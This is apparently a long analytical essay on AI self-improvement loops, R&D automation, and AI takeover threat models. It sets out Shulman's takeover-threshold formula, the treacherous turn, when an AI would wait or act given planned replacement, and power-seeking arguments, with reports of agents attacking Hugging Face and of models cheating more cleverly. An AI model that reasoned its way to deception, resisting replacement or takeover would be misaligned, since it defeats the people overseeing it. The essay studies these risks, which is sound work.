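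Suppose a 1 percent improvement in algorithms directly raises the rate of discovery by 0.4 percent. It also raises AI capability by 0.8 percent, and each 1 percent of capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.5 percent, which adds another 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 percent. The total increase is 0.8 percent, and growth slows because this is less than 1 percent. If AI became more useful in research and the 0.5 rose to 0.8, the total would be 1.04 percent, which is more than 1 percent, so growth would accelerate.

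Because the factors in a self-improvement loop multiply, one weak factor can hold back the whole loop. AI may be very good at writing code but poor at choosing which experiments to run, or there may not be enough compute for the experiments. Human labor, data and training compute could also run short.

AI might also speed up only some of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. Overall efficiency rises by a factor of 1.98, and no further improvement to that process could bring it to 2. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration like this a growth spurt, and they consider it likely because AI will probably be better at some parts of model training than others.

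New algorithms may also need more compute to be useful. An appendix gives an extreme case in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the level of the algorithms, *T* is training compute, and "min" means the smaller of the two. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further adds nothing unless training compute also increases. Real progress is unlikely to stop so abruptly, but past gains in algorithms have been larger for bigger training runs, so an intelligence explosion driven by software alone may be harder to sustain than historical averages suggest.

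Money can relieve some of these shortages. More capable AI earns more revenue, which buys chips and data that make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues think this is already happening inside AI companies, but they leave it out of their main calculation, partly because larger economic loops are slower.

### Why the loops do not yet sustain themselves

The calculation measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. The calculation multiplies three quantities, and acceleration is self-sustaining if their product is above 1.

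1. **Return to research.** This is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both tripled each year, so the ratio is 1.
2. **Effect of capability on research.** This is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point, and there is almost no direct evidence about it.
3. **Effect of efficiency on capability.** Each 2.7-fold increase in efficiency adds about 6.5 ECI points.

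The missing number must therefore be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each additional ECI point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15 percent.

To roughly estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from the earlier model's time did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain.

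The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Research also needs other inputs, so speeding up engineers raises total research effort by less than it raises their own output. Both points suggest the loops are weaker than the calculation implies.

But the conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency across all stages of development rises tenfold each year instead of threefold. The table shows the product of the three quantities under each estimate, assuming research effort still triples each year.

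| Annual growth in algorithmic efficiency | Staff twice as productive | Staff four times as productive |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3-fold | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10-fold | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Only the most favorable combination exceeds 1, so "not yet" is a reasonable judgement, though far from certain. The return to research may also be lower than these figures assume, because companies have greatly increased the compute they use for AI research assistants. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months.

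The average since early 2025 also hides a rising trend. Cunningham and colleagues note that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### Narrow and broad capability

Some capabilities might accelerate while others do not. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps improve algorithms, from broad capability, which is useful in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capability has to improve for the self-improvement loop to continue.

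AI could make rapid progress in coding and mathematics while improving slowly at work that is harder to check. A program can quickly check whether new code runs faster, so an AI can try thousands of versions and keep the best. It takes much longer to find out whether a new way of running a hospital works.

Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. A company could therefore have systems that far exceed people at AI research but are still poor at persuading a parliament or managing a factory. A narrow acceleration might still spread, however. An AI working only to improve test scores could discover a way for models to learn from very few examples, which would help with all kinds of work.

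### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index in September 2026. The index uses a scale from the research organization Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of the work, but none of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

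These figures are self-reported, and Claude helped produce them. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 542 categories of different sizes. Claude investigated how staff did the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated they were. A bias that stayed constant over time would affect the 26 percent figure more than the trend. The rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is probably too large to be explained by rating errors alone.

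The index doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If every task took the same amount of time, and the 26 percent that Claude leads now took none while the rest took as long as before, the whole process would be only about 1.35 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to remove 90 percent of the time. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has already run into it, because the time people needed to review code became the constraint as Claude wrote more of it.

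Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code are a poor measure of progress. Anthropic's comparison of people with its models on decisions about what to do next in AI research is more useful. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, while Claude models released in 2025 did so about half the time. This suggests AI is improving at the judgement that people have so far supplied.

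METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and was skeptical about relying on staff surveys. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites research showing that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It adds that Anthropic overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. A company that waited for AL5 before taking precautions might therefore act too late.

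### The warning of September 2026

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a joint paper published on September 28, 2026, has 22 authors, according to 정 (2026) in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*. They include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Some know in detail what leading companies are doing, although the company researchers signed in a personal capacity.

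Some researchers warn that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI systems, but many copies of an AI researcher could run at once, so automation might add the equivalent of millions more. They think preliminary evidence suggests that the resulting feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. 정 reports their view that, within two years, AI could do most research projects that now take months.

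Under the growth equation, years of progress can fit into months even when *r* is below 1 and there is no singularity. Suppose the workforce grows a thousandfold but duplicated effort is severe, with λ at 0.5. Research then becomes about 32 times as fast at first. Suppose β is 0.7, so that *r* is 0.8 and the percentage growth rate falls from the start. If efficiency had been tripling every year before the workforce grew, it would then rise 32-fold in less than two months, compared with just over three years at the old pace.

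The result depends on having enough compute for all those researchers to run experiments. If a compute shortage cut the initial speed-up from 32-fold to fivefold, the same progress would take about eleven months. The result also depends on the generation time. If every important improvement required a new model that took three months to train, a 32-fold gain in two months would be impossible, however many researchers there were.

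InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that researchers acknowledge that hardware limits, work that is hard to automate and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. Their warning does not depend on an explosion being likely. If progress could accelerate within months, governments would have little time to decide how to respond once the acceleration began.

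They want governments to place auditors inside the leading companies and to require reports on how much research AI does, how fast capabilities are improving and how companies divide their research spending. According to InfoCom, they also propose limits on how quickly capabilities may grow. Ord would also have companies report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. As AI does more of the work, new models may keep arriving as slowly as before, or each may arrive sooner than the last. An automation index could confuse these two situations, and generation times would help to tell them apart.

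## When an AI would stop cooperating with people

An AI whose goals differ from ours may have good reasons to help us. People own the computers it runs on, supply the electricity and can switch it off if it misbehaves. Bostrom closed his 2012 paper with a warning against relying on such reasons. He grants that designers might arrange things so that an agent whose only goal is to calculate decimals of pi would calculate the most by promoting human welfare. But if the agent later expected to get more decimals by destroying humanity than by continuing to cooperate, it would turn against people at once, even though its goal had not changed.

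Bostrom's warning concerns agents whose final goals give people no weight. An agent that valued human welfare for its own sake would count harming people as a loss. He also doesn't claim that an AI must eventually stop cooperating, since it would have to be better off without people and strong enough to defeat them. A fast intelligence explosion could make an AI that strong before anyone had time to respond.

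### The takeover threshold

Carl Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "Basic AI Drives" and Catastrophic Risks*, asked when the tendencies Omohundro described would lead an AI into conflict with people. An AI that wants more resources may be able to earn them instead of fighting for them. It has a reason to fight only if it expects to do better by fighting than by cooperating.

The comparison needs three values, all measured by the AI's own utility function. *C* is what it expects from continuing to cooperate, *W* is what it would get from a successful takeover, and *L* is what it would get from a failed one. If *P* is the chance of success, an attempt pays when

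*P* × *W* + (1 − *P*) × *L* > *C*

As long as success is better than failure, this is the same as

*P* > (*C* − *L*) / (*W* − *L*)

Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to an AI and a failed one is worth 0. An AI that gets 0.3 from cooperating should try to take over if its chance of success is above 0.3, but one that gets 0.9 should not try unless its chance is above 0.9. Two systems with the same abilities could therefore behave differently because one gets more from cooperating.

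The threshold also depends on what the AI would get if its attempt failed. If the AI with *C* = 0.3 would still get 0.25 after failing, perhaps because nobody could tell which system was responsible, its threshold falls from 0.3 to about 0.07. Plans to replace an AI can also lower the threshold by reducing what it expects from cooperation. If it learns that a successor with other goals will take over its work next week, *C* might drop to 0.05, and a 6 percent chance of success would be enough for it to stop cooperating.

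People can raise the threshold by giving an AI more to gain from working with them, such as through trade or legal rights. They can also keep *P* low with better security. But the most reliable protection would be an AI that values a takeover less than cooperation. If *W* is 0.8 and *C* is 0.9, the formula gives a threshold above 1, so the AI would not attempt a takeover even if it were certain to win.

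### The treacherous turn

Bostrom developed the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and called the change in behavior a treacherous turn. In his account, an AI cooperates while weak, and may become more cooperative as it gets more intelligent. Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning, becomes a singleton with no rivals left, and reshapes the world to suit its final goals.

A decisive strategic advantage over the rest of the world would bring *P* close to 1. Almost any AI that preferred a successful takeover to cooperation would then attempt one, even if it was already doing very well by cooperating. An AI that gets 0.99 from cooperating would keep doing so at *P* = 0.9 but not at *P* = 0.999.

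Developers who plan to watch an AI in a controlled setting and release it if it behaves well face a problem. A system below the threshold at which it would gain by turning on people would behave well whether or not it cared about them. Bostrom imagines a period in which more intelligent systems keep proving safer, as driverless cars crash less often when their software improves. Developers would have years of good evidence that intelligence makes AI safer, but all of it would come from systems that were still below that threshold.

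An AI might also wait after passing its threshold. Suppose its chance of success is 0.4 now and will be 0.8 in a year, and that failure and replacement are both worth 0 to it. Ignoring whatever it achieves in the meantime, it should wait if it has a better than even chance of still being in place next year with the same goal. Frequent retraining makes waiting less attractive, so the AI might act early, when people would have a better chance of stopping it.

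A turn with no warning at all therefore requires a good deal of patience from more than one system. If 20 systems each had an independent 10 percent chance of misjudging their strength and trying to take over too soon, the chance of at least one such attempt would be about 88 percent. The attack on Hugging Face was a warning of this kind, although the agents were not trying to take over.

### Measuring power without knowing the goal

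Calculating a takeover threshold requires knowing what the AI wants. The convergence thesis is attractive because it seems to allow predictions without that knowledge. Bostrom presents it as one of three ways to predict what a superintelligence would do. The other two are knowing which goal its designers succeeded in giving it and, if it is a digital copy of a human brain, assuming it inherited that person's motives.

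In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney examines how much one can predict about an agent with unknown goals. He models its situation as a decision tree, in which choices and chance events lead to a finite number of final outcomes. Each strategy the agent could choose produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. The agent has more power at a given point in the tree when the set of lotteries it could bring about from there is wider.

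Tarsney represents ignorance of the agent's goals with a randomly generated utility function. He assumes three things about how it is drawn:

- Swapping the utilities of different outcomes gives a function that is just as likely.
- No region of possible utility functions has zero probability.
- The probability that the agent values every outcome equally is zero.

Unlike Gallow, he does not assume that an agent's liking for one outcome tells us nothing about its liking for others.

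He defines three strengths of convergence for a choice between two options. A kind of power is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the option with more of it as the other option. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the option with more of it, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses that option with probability 1. These likelihoods must hold for every probability distribution that meets the three conditions.

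| What the more powerful position offers | Convergence |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other position offers, and at least one more | Strict |
| A set of lotteries that extends beyond the other set in every direction | Absolute |
| The first kind of advantage, but only after relabeling the outcomes | Weak |
| The second kind of advantage, but only after relabeling the outcomes | Strict |

Relabeling outcomes lets us compare positions that lead to different ones. If we ignore which drinks they are, a choice among beer, wine and water offers more options than a choice between tea and coffee, even though it includes neither tea nor coffee.

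The first two rows cover some of the means on Bostrom's list. If an agent is destroyed, the only lottery left is over what would happen without it. A surviving agent could usually get that same lottery by doing nothing, and it has other options too. Free information also never removes an option. Money, energy or computing power could extend the set of available lotteries in every direction if they helped with every possible end, though Tarsney admits that this takes a lot of idealization. Gallow found no general bias towards resources, and the two results are compatible if real resources help with some ends more than others.

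Gallow also objected that power can be defined in a way that makes it useful by definition, which makes the thesis uninteresting. Tarsney replied that his results have consequences for risk. If one position extends an agent's options in every direction, almost any random agent would accept some small risk of a bad outcome to reach it. How large a risk it would accept depends on its goals.

### Options that power cannot rank

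Most real choices close off some possibilities and open others, so none of the positions they lead to includes everything the others offer. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all positions by power could predict the choices of random agents, even in the weakest sense.

His proof uses a choice between two kinds of influence. With four possible outcomes, the first kind lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving each of the other three with a probability of 1/3. The second kind lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the other three with a probability of 1/6.

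An agent that is easy to please might assign a utility of 1 to three outcomes and 0 to the fourth. It gets 1 in the first position, because it can rule out the bad outcome, and 5/6 in the second. An agent that is hard to please might assign 1 to only one outcome and 0 to the rest. It gets 1/3 in the first position and 1/2 in the second. The two agents therefore want different kinds of power, even though each could be random in Tarsney's sense, or very nearly so, because we don't know which outcome is the exceptional one.

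An AI that wants to prevent a few disasters might rather have a veto over government decisions than control of a large company, while an AI that wants one unusual result might prefer the company. Predicting which kind of power an AI would seek therefore requires some evidence about the goals its training produced.

### A good shot at near-absolute power

The prediction becomes easier when an agent could gain near-absolute power. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Every expected-utility maximizer would value this at least as highly as any other position, because it could choose its favorite outcome. No real agent is likely to have absolute power, but the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would be almost as valuable, because small changes in the available lotteries make only small changes in expected utility.

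In the takeover threshold, near-absolute power makes *W* close to the best the agent could hope for, whatever its goals are. We would still need to estimate *C* and *L*. Tarsney similarly says that such power would tempt most agents unless their prospects without it were already very good or seeking it had serious downsides. He expects that we can infer much less about AI systems from convergence in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything like absolute power. Seeking more power there is often risky and can mean giving up other good things, such as a quiet private life.

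Power doesn't always come at other people's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers but would go along with any other suggestion. Each has absolute power over the order, and nobody loses anything. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not defer to each other. Tarsney leaves open exactly when an agent seeking power would also have reason to disempower others, though this is the most important step in an argument that AI would take over.

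Tarsney also leaves out agents that dislike seeking power for its own sake. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, such an aversion is no more likely than an attraction. That assumption is reasonable for a random agent but less so for an AI whose developers have spent months training it to accept human control. Tarsney does not claim that real AI goals will be anything like random, but he points out that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

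### How speed turns a short lead into a large one

Whether an AI could get a good shot at near-absolute power depends partly on how quickly AI improves. If capability doubles at a steady rate, a leader's advantage over a rival is

2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

A project three months ahead of its nearest rival is 1.19 times as capable if capability doubles every year, and 8 times as capable if it doubles every month. Bostrom argues in his book that a fast takeoff would make a decisive strategic advantage more likely, because the leading project might finish its takeoff before the next one had properly started.

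The same formula applies to safety tests. A developer that tests its systems every three months would be relying on evidence from a system about 84 percent as capable as the current one if capability doubled yearly, and only an eighth as capable if it doubled monthly. The AI could have passed its takeover threshold since the last test.

An eightfold lead does not by itself give anyone control of the world. The lead has to be in abilities that help an AI gain power, not just in designing algorithms. The AI would also need time to act, because factories, weapons and political alliances take longer to build than software. If its rivals could copy or steal its methods, they might catch up first.

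The rest of the world could also join forces. Suppose the leading AI controls 10 percent of the world's computing power and uses it eight times as efficiently as everyone else. It would do 10 × 8 = 80 units of work, slightly less than the 90 units everyone else could do together. If it were only 1.19 times as efficient, it would do about 12 units.

The lead may also belong to a company rather than to its AI. A system that runs on its developer's computers has to gain control of them, or persuade the developer to act for it, before it can use the lead for its own purposes. Whoever holds a decisive advantage also has to be willing to use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not use them to impose a world government. Bostrom discusses this case but thinks a superintelligent AI might be less restrained, partly because it would not face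 disagreements among officials.

### Christiano's lectures

In November 2026, in the first of three Hinton Lectures in Toronto, Paul Christiano argued that these conditions could be met soon. He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By "takeover" he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. His definition does not require deaths, but he thinks many people would probably die during or soon after a takeover.

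He had long believed that AI would take off relatively gradually, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). He changed his mind partly because of the speed of recent progress. In the second lecture, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he cited a Center for AI Safety test made up of freelance jobs that take about ten hours. AI systems did less than 2 percent of them acceptably a year earlier, and about 40 percent by November.

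He also said that AI had advanced mathematics more in October 2026 than in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning research sped up in the same way. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he conceded machine learning is messier than mathematics and more limited by computing power. But companies are putting much more effort into automating machine learning research.

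Automated research could raise the odds of a takeover, most directly by making AI systems much more capable within months. Christiano also expects large parts of AI development to become extremely hard for people to follow, so they would have to rely on AI systems to check other AI systems. Automated research might also be difficult to stop. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano's worry that if a company built a very powerful system and held it back for safety reasons, someone might steal it, and the company would then be racing against the thief.

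El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) describes an OpenAI board member's takeover scenario, which starts with something like the Hugging Face attack but involves the AI systems of 2028. Those systems might see people as the main obstacle to getting high scores. They could gain control of one company, spread across the internet, absorb other companies and recruit human allies, with each step making the next one easier. They might use hacking, manipulation, new weapons and robots under their control. People might struggle to agree on a shutdown, especially if their rivals kept using AI or if the AI systems themselves disrupted the effort.

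Christiano gave several probabilities in the autumn of 2026, and they depend on different conditions.

| When | What he estimated | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Catastrophic loss of control within one year | None reported | 4% |
| September | Catastrophic loss of control within three years | None reported | 15% |
| First lecture | AI takeover | People build AI as fast and as easily as they can | About 50% |
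| Second lecture | Sustained acceleration of AI progress | None reported | About two thirds |
| Podcast | Superintelligence within one year | Development does not slow | About one third |
| Podcast | Loss of control within one year | None stated | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Podcast | Loss of control within one year | Full speed, without precautions that slow development much | Well above 10% |

The best-known figure, "something like a coin flip", is his estimate for a case where people build AI in the very fastest way. He doesn't expect them to do that, so he hopes the real probability is much lower. He gave no number for what he does expect and said only that the risk would remain exceptionally high with realistic policy responses. El Diario de Sonora reported the coin flip without its condition, which makes his view sound more pessimistic than it was.

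These figures are all personal judgements, and Christiano says no quantitative model or set of similar past events could supply better ones. In two months he raised his estimate for sustained acceleration from 50 percent to about two thirds, based on data in which he has low confidence. If a takeover within a year would require superintelligence, his full-speed risk for that year should be no higher than one third, the chance he gives of superintelligence by then.

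Paul Christiano separates what AI systems could do from what they would try to do. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, a report on an October briefing, says he sees a real chance that within 6 to 18 months humanity would find it very hard to prevail against AI systems *if* those systems wanted to fight human control. In *Paul Christiano*, the notes to the podcast interview, Patel (2026) adds that Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

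### Replies to the warning

A METR study of Anthropic is some of the evidence that automation is already speeding up AI research. It found that in October 2026 the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), by a writer who works at OpenAI but speaks only for himself, criticizes the alarm that followed. He notes that other skeptics found the study hard to assess because Anthropic had removed so much data from the public version. They also pointed out that the company's spending on computing was growing faster than its models' capabilities.

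The writer agrees that AI should not control the development of its successors without practical human oversight, but he considers this a fairly narrow risk. He thinks fear of recursive self-improvement is leading people to treat any use of AI to improve AI as dangerous, and he worries that this could produce policies that ban progress in important fields such as biomedicine.

He is right that a doubled pace is far from an uncontrollable explosion. If capability used to double every year and now doubles every six months, a three-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable as a rival, instead of 1.19 times. That would hardly let anyone dominate the world. But Christiano is worried about what comes next, and Zvi reports Christiano's view that AI could make ten years of progress in one. At that pace, a three-month lead would make the leader about 5.7 times as capable, and the further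 assumptions about time, rivals and access would matter much more.

The cause of an acceleration in AI progress affects how long it can last more than it affects the threshold at which an AI would stop cooperating. An AI that became powerful because its developer bought more chips would be just as dangerous as one that became equally powerful through better algorithms. But an acceleration that depends on ever greater spending would end when the money or the chips ran out, and governments could limit it by controlling the supply of chips.

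Zvi is sympathetic to Christiano, but thinks many people are likely to reject the idea that a small incident could grow into a takeover. He lists some ways such an incident might end better. An AI that had seized control of its own scoring might have no further ambitions, or it might decide that going further was too risky. People might also notice in time. In the first case, *W* would be hardly greater than what the AI already had. The AI might still want to stop people from taking the scores away, though, and Zvi thinks this alone could lead it to seek much more power.

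The podcast host Prakash Narayanan gives a very different reply in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, a debate with Shapira. Narayanan expects recursive self-improvement within a year but puts the chance of AI doom by 2050 at zero. He argues that no single AI can take control of the future, because many AI systems will compete with each other and someone has to pay for every data center. Competition could keep *P* low for any one system, but it would offer much less protection if the systems worked together, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Narayanan's arguments are good reasons for a lower estimate than Christiano's, but they don't justify an estimate of zero.

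Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and longtime skeptic, has said he sees no credible near-term scenario for human extinction, although he thinks AI could make cyberattacks and biological weapons more dangerous. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* quotes this earlier remark alongside its report on the first lecture. Marcus could be right about extinction even if Christiano is right about takeover, because an AI could take control of the world and leave most people alive if it had some reason to.

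## Whether a fast takeoff would leave human goals as mere means

An AI that had taken control of the world might still look after people if it had a reason to. It might value their welfare for its own sake, or it might find them useful. Many people fear that a fast takeoff would remove both reasons, so that human goals would matter only as means to the AI's own objective, and perhaps not for long. This fear combines three claims:

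1. The AI already values human goals only as means before takeoff begins.
2. Takeoff makes people useless to the AI, so their goals stop mattering even as means.
3. The AI starts with a final concern for people, but repeated redesign turns it into something else.

Each claim needs its own evidence. An AI's values before takeoff depend on how developers trained it. Whether it needs people afterwards depends on what it can do without them, and whether it continues to care about them depends on how faithfully each version passes on its goals. The speed of takeoff alone does not determine any of these.

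### More power with the same goals

An AI whose final goals include human welfare has a reason to promote it at any level of power. A doctor who wants her patients to live still wants this when she moves to a better hospital, where she can do more for them.

But something else the AI wants may outweigh that reason. Suppose the AI values humanity's survival at *w*, and sparing people means giving up other things worth *m*. It spares them if *w* is greater than *m*. This condition doesn't include speed, but the AI's power can change *m*. If *w* is 1,000 and the AI could make 100 paperclips, worth 1 each, from the land and materials people use, it spares them. If new technology lets it make a million paperclips from the same resources, it no longer does, although its goals haven't changed. Thorstad calls this kind of misalignment rapid swamping.

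An AI that values people for their own sake will still sacrifice them if it values what it would gain more. Limiting the value it places on its other goals could prevent this. If the AI valued people at more than 500, and paperclips could never be worth more than 500 to it in total, it would not sacrifice people for paperclips, however powerful it became.

The speed of a takeoff matters mainly because a faster one leaves people less time to find and correct mistakes. Zvi quotes Christiano's worry that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough for people to notice when things start to go wrong. A slow takeoff would end just as badly if nobody used the extra time to correct the AI's goals.

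### Understanding a value and having it

An older worry about training was that an AI would take its instructions too literally. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it would give every living person tumors, because this is the fastest way to test millions of possible drugs. Simple systems do make this kind of mistake. In one case, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head.

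Thorstad thinks we can learn little about superintelligent systems from such examples, because designers should not need to write those systems' goals as crude formulas. He draws on the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argued in 2023 that language models have a consistently high level of moral understanding. This makes the models much less likely to exploit a badly specified goal. Thorstad tried Russell's example on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already well behind the best available. It listed sensible ways to look for a cure. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research, it refused because this would cause unnecessary harm.

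Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a mind can understand a value without having it. *If Anyone Builds It*, which accompanies their book, gives the example of a serial killer, who would probably become more dangerous if he became more intelligent and disciplined. Soares has similarly argued that a language model that can predict how a caring person would talk may not care about anyone.

Their website also gives a reason to discount conversations like the one with GPT-4o. Language models will also claim to be hungry, or to have met someone on vacation ten years ago with an ex-wife, so their descriptions of themselves are weak evidence of what they would do.

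Behavior is better evidence, but the results so far are mixed. Agents rarely took forbidden shortcuts in the workplace tests by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, but many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had identified the attack as outside their task. Christiano argues that when developers penalize cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

Thorstad's argument is convincing for an AI that is trying to do what people want but might misunderstand them, and less convincing for one that understands them but wants something else. But Yudkowsky and Soares do not show that training will produce the second kind of AI. A model could earn approval in training by learning to act on moral reasons or by learning to look good to its graders. Either kind of model would give the right answer about cancer research. To tell them apart, researchers need cases where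 the model would gain from acting badly and believes that nobody will find out.

### What an AI would count as a flaw

If training partly succeeds and the AI begins takeoff with some real concern for people, goal-content integrity helps people, because the AI has a reason to keep that concern when it redesigns itself.

If Anyone Builds It argues that this protection may not last. While correcting what it regards as flaws, an AI might decide it prefers other goals, and all the engineers' progress toward humane ones could be "undone in an afternoon". The site compares this to drug addiction, in which some people change themselves one step at a time until they are no longer willing or able to turn back.

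What happens to human goals in a fast takeoff would depend on whether the AI uses its concern for people when it judges changes to itself. For example, an AI might care about people and also want its goals to be simple. If it judges changes by how good they are for people, it will give up some simplicity, but if it judges them by how simple they make its goals, it may stop caring about people.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's preferences about its own goals to be no kinder than its other preferences. This is reasonable if its drives are accidents of training. The expectation is less clearly right for a language model, because its training text is full of human ideas about what makes someone a better person. But the model may have learned those ideas without using them, so this is again a question about motivation.

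Some people hope to get around the problem by tricking the AI into believing that it already wants a wonderful future for everyone, so that it would redesign itself to match that belief. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is foolish, since an AI able to rebuild itself so reliably would probably also be able to notice the deception.

This kind of drift depends on how many redesigns occur, not on how long they take, so a slower pace helps only if people examine each version and can go back to the previous one.

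### Trade and legal rights

An AI that values people only as means has a reason to keep them alive as long as they are useful. Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) suggests using the law to make that reason last. It argues that people and misaligned AI systems would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would do better by disabling the other, whatever the other did, although both would be better off at peace.

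Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as companies already can. People and AI systems could then make many small trades over a long period, and both would gain more from this than from a war. The proposal requires only that the AI gain more from dealing with people than from getting rid of them, not that it care about them. They think protecting AI systems from needless harm, as the law does for some animals, would do little for human safety.

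The economic principle of comparative advantage gives some support to this idea because it implies that people could have something to sell even to an AI that is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can do 1,000 units of research or 100 units of gardening, while a person can do one unit of either. The AI gives up ten units of research for each unit of gardening it does, while the person gives up only one. Both gain if the person does the gardening and the AI gives them between one and ten units of research for each unit.

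The person may still not earn enough to live on. The AI could do an hour of the person's gardening in 36 seconds, so it would pay at most the value of 36 seconds of its own time for that hour. If computers are scarce and an hour of AI time is worth $10,000, the person could earn up to $100 an hour. If anyone can run another copy of the AI for $1 an hour, the person can earn at most one cent an hour.

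People also need land and energy, which an AI could use for something else. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) warns that AI systems might outcompete people for these and for raw materials. Necessities could then become unaffordable even as total output grew.

People who own land could do very well, as long as the AI has to pay for it. But comparative advantage only compares trade with no trade, and leaves out the possibility that the AI takes the land without paying. Suppose a field is worth 100 a year to the AI, which rents it for 90 and gains another 1 from the owner's labor, so trade is worth 11 a year to it. Seizing the field would bring it 100 a year before the cost of doing so, so the AI would trade only if seizure cost it more than 89 a year. The owner's labor lowers that threshold by only 1.

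Soares takes this reasoning further in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), arguing that a sufficiently capable AI would take people apart once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. The number of horses fell dramatically after people invented the automobile, and he thinks the remaining horses are alive because some people like having them around. Bostrom had similarly written in a note that people might be threats to an AI and are certainly physical resources.

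A defender of legal rights could answer that AIs strong enough to rob people might later rob weaker AIs, so many AIs would have a reason to protect everyone's property. This is a good argument, but the AIs could also agree on laws that protect only themselves, much as slave-owning societies enforced contracts between free people for centuries.

Giving an AI legal rights would probably help most early on, while people still control the courts and the AI would be likely to lose a war. At that stage, rights give the AI more to gain from cooperating, so it would need better odds of success before attempting a takeover. They offer much less protection after a takeoff that makes conquest easy.

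### How much kindness would be enough

An AI might also spare people because it cares about them slightly. Soares and Christiano disagreed about this in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, which addresses what an AI would do if it were completely indifferent to people.

Soares gives two reasons why such an AI would kill everyone. First, plants and animals contain energy that it could use to do whatever it wants faster. The sun has far more energy, but an indifferent AI has no reason to choose between them, so it would use both as long as living things provided more energy than it took to extract. Even if it left them alone, surrounding the sun with solar collectors would freeze the Earth. Second, people who had built one superintelligence could build another that might compete with the first. Soares thinks killing them would be easier for the AI than watching them forever.

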